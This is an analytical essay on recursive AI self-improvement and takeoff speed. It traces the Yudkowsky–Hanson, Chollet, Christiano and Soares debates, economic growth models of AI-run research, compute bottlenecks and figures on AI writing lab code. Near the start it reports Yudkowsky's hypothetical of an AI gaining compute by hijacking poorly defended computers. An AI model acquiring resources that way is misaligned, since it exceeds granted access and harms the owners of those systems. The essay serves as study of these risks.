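Yudkowsky thought an AI's progress might jump for reasons other than self-improvement, such as a sudden increase in computing power. He imagined an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make all the changes it had planned. If it got 10,000 times as much computing power, by renting it or by taking over badly defended computers on the internet, it might work only ten times faster, but it would still finish in five years. Each later improvement would also run on all the new hardware, so it would be more likely to lead to others. Similarly, adding uranium to a nuclear pile can make it critical without changing how any atom behaves.

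Hijacked computers would probably help less today than he supposed, because training a large neural network requires chips with very fast connections between them. Data centres have these connections, but the AI or its owners would need the money to rent one.

Yudkowsky also doubted that many ordinary minds could match one large one. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees can't do what one person can. People solve hard problems in groups because they can't build one bigger person. An AI could expand onto more hardware and hold a whole research field in a single mind. He contrasted our ancestors' brains, which grew roughly fivefold over five million years, with an AI that might get five thousand times more hardware in five minutes.

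He expected the real explosion to start when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do. The AI would have to be able to rewrite a standard AI textbook, not just edit its own code, and he guessed that this would take roughly human-level ability. Most of today's self-editing agents don't meet this standard.

### Hanson's imaginary company

Hanson opened with a hypothetical investment proposal. A company called UberTool has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep its best tools to itself and use them to make better ones until it can enter almost any industry and win. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

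The plan isn't absurd, because tools often improve one another. Sometimes a group of tools improves together unusually quickly, in what Hanson calls a storm of mutual improvement, but these storms usually die out. By his count, no more than three in history, such as the transitions to farming and industry, have been large and lasting enough to change the world economy's growth rate. He estimates that the economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every thousand years under farming, and every 15 years under industry.

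Hanson thought another such change was likely, but he gave several reasons to doubt that one project would capture it. Together, these reasons make a strong case.

Most useful tools depend on thousands of small insights from the many people who make and use them. A secretive project would have to produce nearly all of these insights itself, while its competitors shared the work.

Knowledge also leaks between competitors. According to Hanson, the best competitor's lead tends to be larger if quality depends on a few crucial choices, and smaller if competitors can copy one another, use the same standards or need one another's products. The first successful form of life apparently wiped out every other form. Farming and industry spread much more evenly, and Hanson attributed this mainly to leaks of information, which he expected to continue.

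He also questioned whether recursion was new. Many important inventions had let people deliberately change something they previously could not, and each gave them more ways to improve everything else. Yet growth rates had rarely changed. He saw no reason to treat changes to a mind's design as a special case.

Yudkowsky replied that Hanson's graph of economic output over time obscured the fact that human brains had stayed the same throughout. He wanted to compare the thinking that went into progress with its results, and then ask what would happen if those results improved the thinking. The question was reasonable, but he had no data to answer it. Hanson could at least point to past growth, but he had only a few changes in growth rate to generalize from, and nobody had improved their own brain during any of them.

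### Why Engelbart's team did not take over

Hanson's real-world example was Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who proposed in 1962 that people could use computers to build better tools for building better tools. His team developed the mouse, hypertext and a working online publishing system. In 1968 he demonstrated these, along with video conferencing, to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. He saw before almost anyone else that computer tools were unusually useful for improving one another, and he had a skilled team working on this.

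According to Hanson, Engelbart's work was close to an ideal test of UberTool. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Their tools did not seem to make them radically better at improving those tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped much, because the team would still have lacked the thousands of smaller insights that make such software useful. He asked why anyone should expect a small group of AIs to succeed where Engelbart had failed.

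Yudkowsky answered that a computer mouse is not recursive enough. It might make people 10% better at some kinds of work, but it doesn't design better mice, and people still had to do much of the research even with computers. The loop's $k$ was well below 1. He suggested that things might have turned out differently if every click had permanently raised Engelbart's IQ by one point.

Hanson doubted the 10% figure and asked whether office workers with modern computers were really only 10% more productive than those in 1950, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that he meant improvements that people could reinvest in making still better tools. He said that some programmers still used Emacs, a text editor from the 1970s, and doubted that computer science would be very far behind if nobody had invented the mouse.

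Neither had measured this. Hanson can explain why Engelbart's team did not take off by the missing small insights, and Yudkowsky by the unchanged brains, so the case can't settle which explanation is right. It does show, as Yudkowsky accepted, that tools that help make better tools are not enough by themselves for a takeoff.

Yudkowsky and Hanson had a similar disagreement about why Eurisko stalled. Yudkowsky said it lacked insight, the kind of abstract understanding that makes many problems easier at once, as calculus did. Hanson found it plausible that, as Lenat said, Eurisko knew too little. If Lenat was right, a better-designed AI would still have to acquire a great deal of knowledge, much of which other people would also have.

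### Go, and a takeoff without self-improvement

In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a version of its Go program that learned entirely from games against itself, without human games or strategies. Within three days of training, it outplayed the version that had beaten one of the world's best players in 2016. It also rediscovered many of the moves that people had worked out over centuries.

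Yudkowsky saw this as evidence against Hanson. One laboratory had used a fairly simple design, without components from a wide community, to go far beyond all human knowledge of a difficult game. In about two years, computers had gone from losing to professionals to playing far better than them. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not predicted such rapid progress and had lost money betting against it.

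In 2008, Yudkowsky treated recursive self-improvement as the most important reason to expect a hard takeoff, though not the only one. After AlphaGo Zero, he said that AI might not need it at all. DeepMind's researchers had improved and simplified the program, which had not redesigned itself, and their changes alone had produced a jump that looked like foom.

The evidence from Go is weaker than he made it sound, because the rules of Go provide a perfect evaluator that takes very little computation, and very few real tasks have one. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised a different objection, that few people had been working on Go programs and there was little money in them, so one well-funded group could easily leap ahead. He expects smaller jumps where many companies are already competing to improve a product.

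### Chollet on intelligence and its setting

A month or so after AlphaGo Zero, François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, published an essay arguing against the idea of an intelligence explosion. He wrote that intelligence depends on the body, surroundings, upbringing and a civilisation's tools and knowledge, and is not a quantity stored in a brain. A human brain in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea would probably not survive for long. Most people with exceptionally high IQs don't achieve exceptional things, because circumstances matter too. He concluded that improving an AI's "brain" would soon stop helping, just as speeding up one machine on an assembly line stops helping once the others can't keep up.

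Chollet also argued that science is already a self-improving system. Scientists improve their instruments and methods, and their numbers have grown enormously. Yet he thought progress in a typical field had been roughly linear, because discoveries get harder to make and larger communities are harder to coordinate.

Yudkowsky replied within weeks. He accepted that intelligence needs suitable surroundings but denied that this limits it to anywhere near the human level. Chimpanzees live on the same planet as people but don't build rockets, even when people raise them. Human brains evolved for life on the savannah, but people have used them to reach the Moon. Both facts suggest that a better brain can make an enormous difference in the same world.

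Yudkowsky is more convincing in this exchange about whether brains matter, but the argument about science doesn't depend on the octopus. He could answer, as he had said to Hanson, that scientists have always had the same human brains. That explains how AI research might differ from past science, but it doesn't show that discoveries would stop getting harder. An AI also starts from a much better position than a brain in an octopus, because it can read what people have written and run experiments on a computer. Its surroundings therefore limit it mainly when experiments are slow or expensive.

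### Weaker self-improvers come first

Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be emulations, software copies of scanned human brains. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes, machine learning has advanced much faster than brain scanning, which makes his position less relevant. In 2018 Christiano restated the case for a smoother takeoff without relying on emulations, and he has been its main defender since.

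His central argument is that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving AI, somebody will build one that is quite good at it, and before that, a mediocre one. Companies will use the weaker systems as soon as they are worth the cost. By the time the extremely good one arrives, research will already be moving quickly and most of the easy improvements will have been made, so it will make less difference than if no weaker systems had come first.

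Yudkowsky replied that a weaker predecessor may exist too briefly, or do too little, to make the takeoff gradual. In Chicago, an almost critical nuclear pile existed only about an hour before the critical one. The Wright brothers' earlier machines could not fly under their own power at all, so they were not just aeroplanes that flew 80% slower.

The pile supports Christiano's view more than this suggests. Below the threshold, the radiation settled at a higher level each time $k$ rose. By the sum above, a self-improving AI would multiply its programmers' improvements by 10 when $k$ was 0.9 and by 100 when it was 0.99. Anyone who measured this multiplier would see the threshold coming, as Fermi did. The warning would be less useful the faster $k$ rose. If a single discovery raised $k$ from 0.5 to 1.1, there might be no warning.

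### The argument in 2022

In 2022 Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that Yudkowsky had co-founded, tried to explain why people still emphasized recursive self-improvement. He wrote that its important lesson was that a sufficiently smart AI would quickly improve until it left people far behind, and had never been to expect a seed AI. He said he had mainly learned over the previous decade that people might "fumble" their way to an AI with dramatic abilities before it did much self-improvement.

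Christiano thought this missed the disagreement. He considered improving AI one of many jobs that people do, and saw no reason why AI should be much better at that job than at others. If anything, he expected AI to surpass people at somewhere between 15% and 60% of tasks before it surpassed them at AI research, though he said he had made up the range. He expected AI tools to take over parts of the research first, while people did the rest. Progress would accelerate over years rather than decades, and companies would share many of the improvements.

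He also argued that the interesting question is always how long the improvements take, not whether $k$ passes 1, since even very weak systems can have a $k$ above 1. The 290-year doubling time raises the same difficulty.

Soares replied that his own view did not depend much on self-improvement. He argued that ordinary natural selection had pushed our ancestors across some threshold that chimpanzees did not cross, after which culture produced most of the progress. He expected AI to cross a similar threshold, and possibly others that nobody had foreseen. He suspected that he and Yudkowsky had sometimes failed to distinguish this threshold from the one for self-improvement. He also thought that a cleanly designed mind could start improving itself more easily than a "huge opaque model" could, so self-improvement might not matter until after the most dangerous period.

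Another participant added that people did not evolve one ability for astronomy and another for chemistry. The same brain could do both, and once people worked out how to do science, many sciences developed rapidly, within a few centuries. An AI that learned to do one science might similarly gain the rest almost at once. Christiano asked whether anything in current machine learning behaved like this, or whether the argument rested entirely on the comparison with chimpanzees.

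That comparison is a single case. Unlike evolution, companies are trying to build AI that can do research, so they are likely to notice and use partial successes that evolution had no reason to favour. Still, relying on thresholds doesn't by itself make Soares's argument weak, because a model's overall prediction error can fall smoothly while a particular skill appears quite suddenly.

If his reply is right, a hard takeoff could happen even if AI systems never understood their own workings, so one happening would not be evidence that self-modelling was the cause.

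### Predictions and events since 2020

In 2008, Yudkowsky predicted that progress would either stall or explode once an AI took over its own improvement. People still direct the research at AI companies, so the fairly continuous progress since 2020 is compatible with his prediction. These years count more clearly against his expectation that AI would reach that point through programs that could read and redesign their own thinking. One of his readers made a better guess in 2008, that a working AI would have a fairly short program, which people had already optimized well, and a mind made up of a vast number of learned coefficients that it would struggle to reorganise.

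Hanson's record is mixed as well. He expected brain emulations to come first, and they did not. A few general training methods have produced models that translate, write code and solve mathematics problems without a separate component for each task, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But these models needed to learn from an enormous quantity of human writing, which fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge. Hanson has also been right so far that no single project would get far ahead of the others. Several companies have trained models of similar ability, and their methods spread through published papers, openly released models and staff who change jobs. Yudkowsky can reply that nobody has yet built the kind of AI whose lead he was worried about.

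Chollet's view is the hardest to compare with events because the answer depends on what one measures. Benchmark scores have risen very quickly, but they are weak evidence of whether the pace of science as a whole has changed.

Christiano made the most specific predictions. In 2022 he expected that AI which helped to improve AI would look like ordinary programming and machine-learning research. It would work in a fairly "dumb" way, by trying many things and taking small steps. He expected large laboratories to build the leading systems, with computing budgets of at least hundreds of millions of dollars. This describes the present well. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine both work by trying many small changes. After OpenAI described how its researchers use coding agents, the software developer Willison (2026) remarked that it was apparently "RSI day at OpenAI". He uses "RSI" to mean AI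 systems that help to train their successors, which is much closer to Christiano's picture than to a seed AI.

These successes don't refute Soares, who said he could not make sharp predictions from his models about what the field would achieve in the near term. Christiano himself suggested that if they agreed about the next five years, neither should treat those years as evidence against the other's view.

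Christiano expected that by the time AI doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields. His median estimate was about $1 trillion. This prediction could still turn out to be clearly wrong if a laboratory's AI doubled the speed of its research while similar systems were of little use elsewhere. That outcome would look much more like the takeoff Yudkowsky described.

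## When self-improvement compounds and when it fades

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed partly because neither had quantified how much a better mind would help to build the next one. Yudkowsky made this the central question of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. An AI can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, each of which lets it do more thinking. He called the gains from this process "returns on cognitive reinvestment", and wanted each side to write down how it expected these returns to behave, so that people could check the claims against history.

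He calls the result of poor returns an "intelligence fizzle". In many search problems, each equal step in performance takes many times more computing than the last, so $w$ units of work produce a gain of only about $\log(w)$. If each tenfold increase in work adds one unit of gain, an AI that does a million units of work gains 6 units. If it adds those 6 to the original million and tries again, it gains 6.000003, so reinvestment has achieved almost nothing. He writes that in such a world, millions of copies of von Neumann would get little more done than one.

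With better returns, AIs might gradually join the world economy and raise its growth rate, which is roughly Hanson's view. Yudkowsky's case for an explosion rests mainly on his earlier arguments from human evolution and the unchanging human brain. Neither measures the returns on self-improvement, because none of our ancestors used a better brain to design the next one.

The philosopher David Chalmers called the key premise the "proportionality thesis": if one system is more intelligent than another by some amount, the systems it can design are more intelligent by the same amount. If every generation were 10% better than the last, the fiftieth successor would be about 117 times as capable as the original. But the thesis doesn't specify how long a generation takes, and it depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example of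 Elo ratings in chess. A program that gains the same number of Elo points every year improves steadily on that scale, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially.

Bostrom put time back in. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he wrote the speed of improvement as a fraction:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}.$$

A system's rate of improvement can be written as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. An AI that works on itself adds more optimization power as it gets smarter, but recalcitrance also rises if the easy improvements run out. Progress speeds up only if optimization power grows faster than recalcitrance, and the formula alone doesn't determine whether it will.

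### A growth model with two exponents

Economists have a standard equation for research that gives both halves of Bostrom's fraction a definite form. It comes from work by Charles Jones in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{1-b}R^{\,l}.$$

Here $A$ is software capability, which recent models usually treat as efficiency, or how much AI work a given computer can do. $R$ is research effort, and $c$ sets the overall pace. The exponent $b$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent $l$ measures how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work.

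If $R$ stays fixed and $b$ is above zero, every doubling of $A$ takes longer than the one before. Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed set of computers. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so $R$ is proportional to $A$. The growth rate of $A$ is then proportional to $A^{l-b}$, and each doubling of $A$ multiplies the next doubling time by

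$$2^{\,b-l}.$$

Take $l=1$ and a first doubling of 12 months. The result depends entirely on $b$.

| | $b=0.8$ | $b=1$ | $b=1.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.4 | 12 | 14.3 |
| Third | 9.1 | 12 | 17.0 |
| Fifth | 6.9 | 12 | 24.0 |
| Tenth | 3.4 | 12 | 57.1 |
| Time for all ten | 5.8 years | 10 years | 24.6 years |

With $b=0.8$, keeping the same pace after a doubling takes about 1.74 times as much research, because ideas have become harder to find. The AI can now do twice as much research, so the next doubling comes sooner. With $b=1.25$, keeping the same pace would take 2.38 times as much research, which is more than the AI can do, so the next doubling takes longer.

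The doubling times for $b=0.8$ add up to a finite total:

$$12 + 10.4 + 9.1 + \dots = \frac{12}{1-2^{-0.2}} \approx 93 \text{ months}.$$

In the model, $A$ therefore passes every finite level in less than eight years. With $b=1.25$, the total has no limit. Progress keeps slowing but never stops, and a thousandfold improvement in 25 years would still be enormous.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues against an intelligence explosion on the grounds that good ideas get harder to find, so research brings diminishing returns. He is right about most fields. But $b$ is above zero in every column of the table, including the one that runs off to infinity, so diminishing returns rule out acceleration only if they are steep enough to outweigh the growth in research effort. Thorstad's objection is stronger against people who treat acceleration as the default, because the model gives no reason to expect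 0.8 rather than 1.25.

### Why the model breaks before infinity

A real AI wouldn't become infinitely capable after 93 months, because a fixed computer can't do unlimited work however good its software is. By the time a doubling took less than a day, $A$ would be about nine trillion times its starting value. Long before then, $b$ would probably rise as the algorithms approached the best possible ones.

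The model also treats improvement as continuous, whereas real systems improve in steps. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum above zero, only a finite number of trips fit into any finite period. Each trip adds a finite amount, so capability can't become infinite by any particular date, however large the steps are.

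If each round of self-improvement multiplies speed by the same amount, speed can grow without limit in a finite time only if the rounds shorten towards zero fast enough. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. In practice, chip factories take time to build and models take time to train, which limits how short each round can get.

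A minimum generation time would change the $b=0.8$ case well before any limit on capability did. Suppose each doubling needs its own three-month training run. By the eleventh doubling, after about six years, the doubling time has fallen to that minimum. From then on, $A$ grows sixteenfold a year, which is extremely fast, but this is ordinary exponential growth and its doubling time stays constant. The paper expects a similar course, in which growth accelerates as machines replace people in the loop, settles at a high but steady rate, and then levels off.

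According to the paper, such a takeoff could still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace then held steady, laboratories would fit a decade of progress into each year.

The paper also makes a basic criticism of treating $A$ as efficiency. Doubling efficiency provides twice as many AI researchers of the same quality, which is an explosion of labour rather than intelligence. The paper suggests the model may understate potential progress, since the researchers could also work on becoming smarter. However, if research depends on insights that no number of mediocre researchers would have, doubling their number could achieve much less than the model assumes.

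### Estimating the returns

The ratio $l/b$ is known as the return to research. AI-run research accelerates if it is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. In the two worked cases, it is 1.25 and 0.8. Researchers can estimate it from the past without knowing $l$ and $b$ separately, because when growth is steady,

$$\frac{l}{b} = \frac{\text{growth rate of } A}{\text{growth rate of } R}.$$

Cunningham and colleagues collect the available estimates. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have recently grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so they assume that total research effort roughly triples each year. If so, a return of 0.8 would make software about 2.4 times as efficient each year, and a return of 1.25 about 3.9 times. Telling whether the loop compounds or fades requires distinguishing between these two growth rates.

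Present estimates don't establish whether the return is above or below 1. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level fell to a third each year. With research effort tripling each year, that puts the return close to 1. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found improvements of 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest, while Ho's later estimate for Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, was tenfold a year. The estimates differ partly because the tenfold figure covers the whole development process and the lower ones cover only the main stage of training. Together, they imply returns from about 0.4 to 2.1.

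The most prominent argument that returns may be high enough is Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025). They conclude from past software progress that, if AI automates AI research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. This is consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' observation that software progress has not been self-sustaining, because people did that research and better software did not produce more people. In the model, automation adds $l$ to the exponent of $A$, so progress that was slowing before automation can speed up afterwards, even with the same historical value of $b$.

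The estimate may not apply to full automation, though. It measures how much progress came from adding researchers and computers together, but full automation would add a huge number of AI researchers while the supply of computers grew much more slowly.

### The computing bottleneck

In a 2017 reply to Bostrom, Sebastian Benthall argued that data and hardware limit intelligence more than algorithms do, so an AI can't get far by rewriting its own software. For present AI research, the most important form of this objection is that researchers need computers to run experiments. According to a figure that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs.

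The growth model shows how much this could matter. Suppose thinking and experiments contribute equally to research, so that

$$R = \sqrt{\text{thinking}\times\text{experiments}}.$$

A hundred times as much thinking with the same number of experiments then produces only ten times as much research. In the $b=0.8$ case, each doubling of $A$ raises research effort by 41% instead of 100%. The first three doublings take 12, 14.8 and 18.2 months, so a loop that had been accelerating fades. If research needed thinking and experiments in fixed proportions, extra thinking would add nothing.

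Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate, from changes in the relative price of researchers and computing power, how well AI companies can substitute researchers for the computing power used in experiments. Their results were inconclusive.

The best reply is that better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. If a new training method needs half the computing, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on the same machines. If each doubling of $A$ halved the computing needed for every experiment, the bottleneck would disappear and the doubling times would return to 12, 10.4 and 9.1 months. With $b=0.8$, the loop still accelerates if each doubling of $A$ allows at least 52% more experiments.

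This reply works only if small experiments are informative about large models. Gundlach and colleagues found that many algorithmic improvements help far more at large scale, so a laboratory may have to keep testing at the largest scale it can afford. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme model in which capability is

$$C = \min(A,T)\times T,$$

where $T$ is training computing. If $T$ is 10, raising $A$ from 1 to 10 lifts capability from 10 to 100, but raising it any further adds nothing until somebody buys more computers.

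They also suggest that the historical record may overstate this problem, because companies expected to have ever more computing power and so looked for algorithms that work well at large scale. An AI with a fixed number of computers would have a reason to look for methods that improve small training runs, as university laboratories already do, though nobody knows how many such methods exist.

Some evidence suggests that AI agents run short of good ideas as they search harder. METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. Human contributors' work costs an estimated $2,500 for each 1% speed-up. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply than that, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars. The agents' result comes from a single run on a program that many skilled people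 had already optimized, so it is weak evidence about less explored problems.

A company can also ease a shortage of computing power by selling its AI and buying more chips with the revenue. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in their broadest model, and it can produce acceleration even if the software loop alone would fade. That acceleration would come from revenue rather than from the AI's understanding of itself.

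### Many levels of improvement

If one kind of improvement runs out, an AI might turn to another. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, count about 30 possible levels and sublevels of improvement, including faster chips, more data, better learning methods and rewritten code. They assume that diminishing returns limit the gain at each level to a factor of two. If the gains multiply, the total gain is a factor of $2^{30}$, or just over a billion. They conclude that an AI starting at human level could become a mild superintelligence without recursive self-improvement.

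Some evidence from computer chess suggests that gains from separate improvements multiply. Adding processors to a chess program helps less and less, and so does making each processor faster. But when programmers did both, the combined effect was about the product of the two separate effects.

This is a good argument against assuming that progress ends when one approach stops yielding gains, but the figure of a billion isn't credible. Gains multiply only when each one applies to the whole job. If the 30 levels were 30 stages of a job that each took a minute, doubling the speed of one stage would save 30 seconds, and doubling the speed of all of them would cut the total from 30 minutes to 15. Real systems fall somewhere between this case and full multiplication, and the twofold gain at each level is a guess.

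Cunningham and colleagues use similar arithmetic to explain why AI progress might come in "growth spurts". Suppose training involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process use 100 times less computing, the total falls from 2 units to 1.01, so training becomes almost twice as efficient. Another hundredfold improvement to the same process then saves less than 1%. Progress could look explosive for a while and then stall until AI learned to improve the other process too.

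Some improvements also have a low ceiling. If a program runs a chip at 50% of its full speed, no rewriting can make it more than twice as fast. AlphaEvolve's improvements to matrix multiplication are an example. Such optimization is easy to automate, but its gains may run out soonest.

The same problem could cause AI research to speed up more than the rest of the economy. An AI might improve rapidly at tasks with clear tests, such as coding and optimizing algorithms, and use those gains to improve further. If it stayed poor at tasks where success is hard to measure, the software loop could accelerate while medicine and business did not keep up. That would be a takeoff in one sense, but not by Christiano's definition, which depends on world output.

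### Are present loops strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues have also tried to work out whether AI progress is already self-sustaining. Their condition multiplies the strength of each link in the loop:

$$\text{return to research} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

An elasticity, written $\varepsilon$, is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ measures how strongly research effort responds to AI capability, and $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ measures how strongly capability responds to software efficiency. If research effort is proportional to $A$, these two elasticities multiply to 1, and the condition becomes $l/b>1$.

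They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Based on how scores have risen with training compute, they estimate that each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They assume a return to research of 1, so those 4.5 points must double research effort for the loop to keep its pace. By their calculation, each point must raise research productivity by about 15%, or closer to 17% with compounding.

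Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the productivity gain between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported that a recent model made them about four times as productive. If the earlier model had added nothing to their productivity, that is a gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself.

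Their conclusion is reasonable but depends heavily on uncertain numbers. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Ho later estimated, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, so the same 9% would be enough. But if AI had only doubled productivity, the gain would be about 4% per point, which is below the threshold under either estimate.

The 9% is also an average over a period when AI was probably becoming more useful in research. If the first 8 of those 16 points added 1% each, the last 8 must have added about 18% each to reach a fourfold gain. In that case, the loop could now be above the threshold even though the average is below it. Cunningham and colleagues accept that the response is probably increasing and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

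*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that a loop can pass the test today and fail it next year, or the reverse, so even an accurate measurement over a limited range can't confirm or exclude an explosion. It recommends also tracking the generation time and whether the response to each improvement is getting stronger.

### Gain, difficulty and delay

A growth model with a delay can show how a loop might cross the threshold without anyone noticing. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number, similar to the one that epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease:

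$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}.$$

The gain $a$ is how much a small improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research. $\chi$ is the share of that gain that reaches the next system after testing, training and deployment. The hardening rate $\sigma$ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Small improvements compound when $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}}$ is above 1 and fade when it is below 1, just as with $k$ in the comparison with Fermi's pile.

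If the pipeline loses nothing and capability is measured as the logarithm of $A$, the earlier growth model is a special case with $a=l$ and $\sigma=b$. Its two worked examples have reproduction numbers of 1.25 and 0.8.

In Burtsev's model, adding researchers or computers speeds up progress without changing $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}}$, so rapid progress is poor evidence that a loop is compounding. A loop whose $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}}$ has just passed 1 is compounding, but it may be growing too slowly to distinguish from ordinary progress.

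The delay $\tau$, the time before an improvement returns as better research, limits how fast a compounding loop can grow. However much effort a laboratory adds, a small extra gain can't double in less than

$$\tau\,\frac{\ln 2}{\ln \mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}}}.$$

With a delay of six months, that minimum is six months if the reproduction number is 2 and about 19 months if it is 1.25. The laboratory can go faster only by shortening the delay or raising the reproduction number.

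Burtsev then simulates a research programme whose difficulty rises without limit as ability approaches a fixed ceiling. He places broad human-level ability halfway to the ceiling and superintelligence 80% of the way there, uses a six-month delay, and varies only the gain.

| Gain $a$ | Years to human level | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
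| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

He chose the 24 years to fit expert surveys and chose most of the other numbers for illustration, so the table isn't a forecast. But it does show that the threshold matters less than one might expect. With a gain of 0.5, the reproduction number never reaches 1, yet superintelligence arrives about 22 years earlier than without feedback. With a gain of 3, the number rises above 1 only briefly and falls back below it before AI reaches human level, yet the second interval still shrinks from 72 years to 12.

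With a gain of 15, AI goes from human level to superintelligence in about five months. That is close to a hard takeoff, but it still ends when rising difficulty pushes the reproduction number back below 1. A new architecture or training method could raise the ceiling and start another burst.

The model also bears on Hanson's argument that knowledge leaks between competitors. Suppose each improvement at one of two similar laboratories leads to further improvements worth 0.7 of the original there and 0.4 at its rival. Progress at either laboratory alone would fade, because 0.7 is below 1, but together they gain 1.1 from each improvement of 1, so their joint progress compounds. Leaks could therefore help start a takeoff that involves every laboratory, even if they keep any single laboratory from pulling far ahead.

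### Where self-modelling would enter

None of these models has a term for how well an AI understands itself. Turchin and Denkenberger come closest, because they list self-modelling first among the conditions for an AI to start improving itself. But they get their billionfold estimate by multiplying thirty factors of two, so it would be the same for an AI that found every improvement by trial and error.

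A self-model could still affect several of the quantities in the equations. In Burtsev's model, an AI that predicted which changes would fail later tests could raise $\chi$, the share of gains that survive. But $\chi$ can't exceed 1, so if half the potential gain already survives, perfect foresight could at most double the reproduction number. An AI that needed fewer trials could also shorten the delay. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, both effects would be part of $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, along with everything else that makes a more capable AI better at research, such as faster coding and wider reading.

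In the growth model, a self-model would have to do more than speed up research by a fixed factor to turn a fading loop into a compounding one. Suppose it lets an AI skip half of its experiments because it can tell in advance that they will fail. The AI then gets twice as much research from the same computers. With $b=0.8$, the first doubling takes 6 months instead of 12, and the whole series of doublings ends after about 46 months instead of 93. With $b=1.25$, progress is also twice as fast but still fades, with the first three doublings taking 6, 7.1 and 8.5 months.

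A fixed advantage changes $c$, which sets the pace, but does not change the exponents. To reverse the trend with $b=1.25$, the self-model would have to keep improving along with the AI. Each doubling of $A$ would need to increase the useful research per experiment by at least 19%, on top of the extra research from having twice as many AI researchers.

Researchers could measure this directly by giving an AI the same computing budget with and without information about its own workings, such as its past failures or readings of its activations, and comparing the improvements it finds. Repeating the comparison with each new model would show whether the advantage grows, and how fast. Cunningham and colleagues list data they would like from AI companies, including spending, staff numbers and the use of computing, but they don't list a comparison of this kind.

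## How much AI systems now contribute to building their successors

AI companies have started to publish some of the data these models need. In 2026 Anthropic reported how much of its code Claude writes and how much of its research Claude leads, and OpenAI reported on its own research agents. In November METR published an outside estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving. The figures are largest for single tasks and smallest for the pace of a whole company.

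### From lines of code to overall speed

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

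Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative, because its records miss some of the lines Claude wrote, and other programs rather than people wrote some of the rest. It also says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because counting lines ignores their quality.

Even an exact count wouldn't show how much sooner the next model will be ready. Suppose a project takes ten days, and AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster. Eight of the days shrink to 0.8, but the other two stay as they were, so the project takes 2.8 days and is about 3.6 times faster overall. In general, if AI makes a share $p$ of the work $s$ times faster, the overall speed-up is

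$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}.$$

If an AI instantly finished 80% of the work in a ten-day project, the rest would still take two days, so the project could be at most five times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

The real gain could be much smaller, because Anthropic's 80% is a share of the code, and writing code is only part of research. If programming took three of the ten days, and AI wrote 80% of the code ten times faster, the project would still take over 7.8 days, which is only about 1.3 times faster. AI can also help with the other seven days, for example by analysing results, but the experiments still take time to run.

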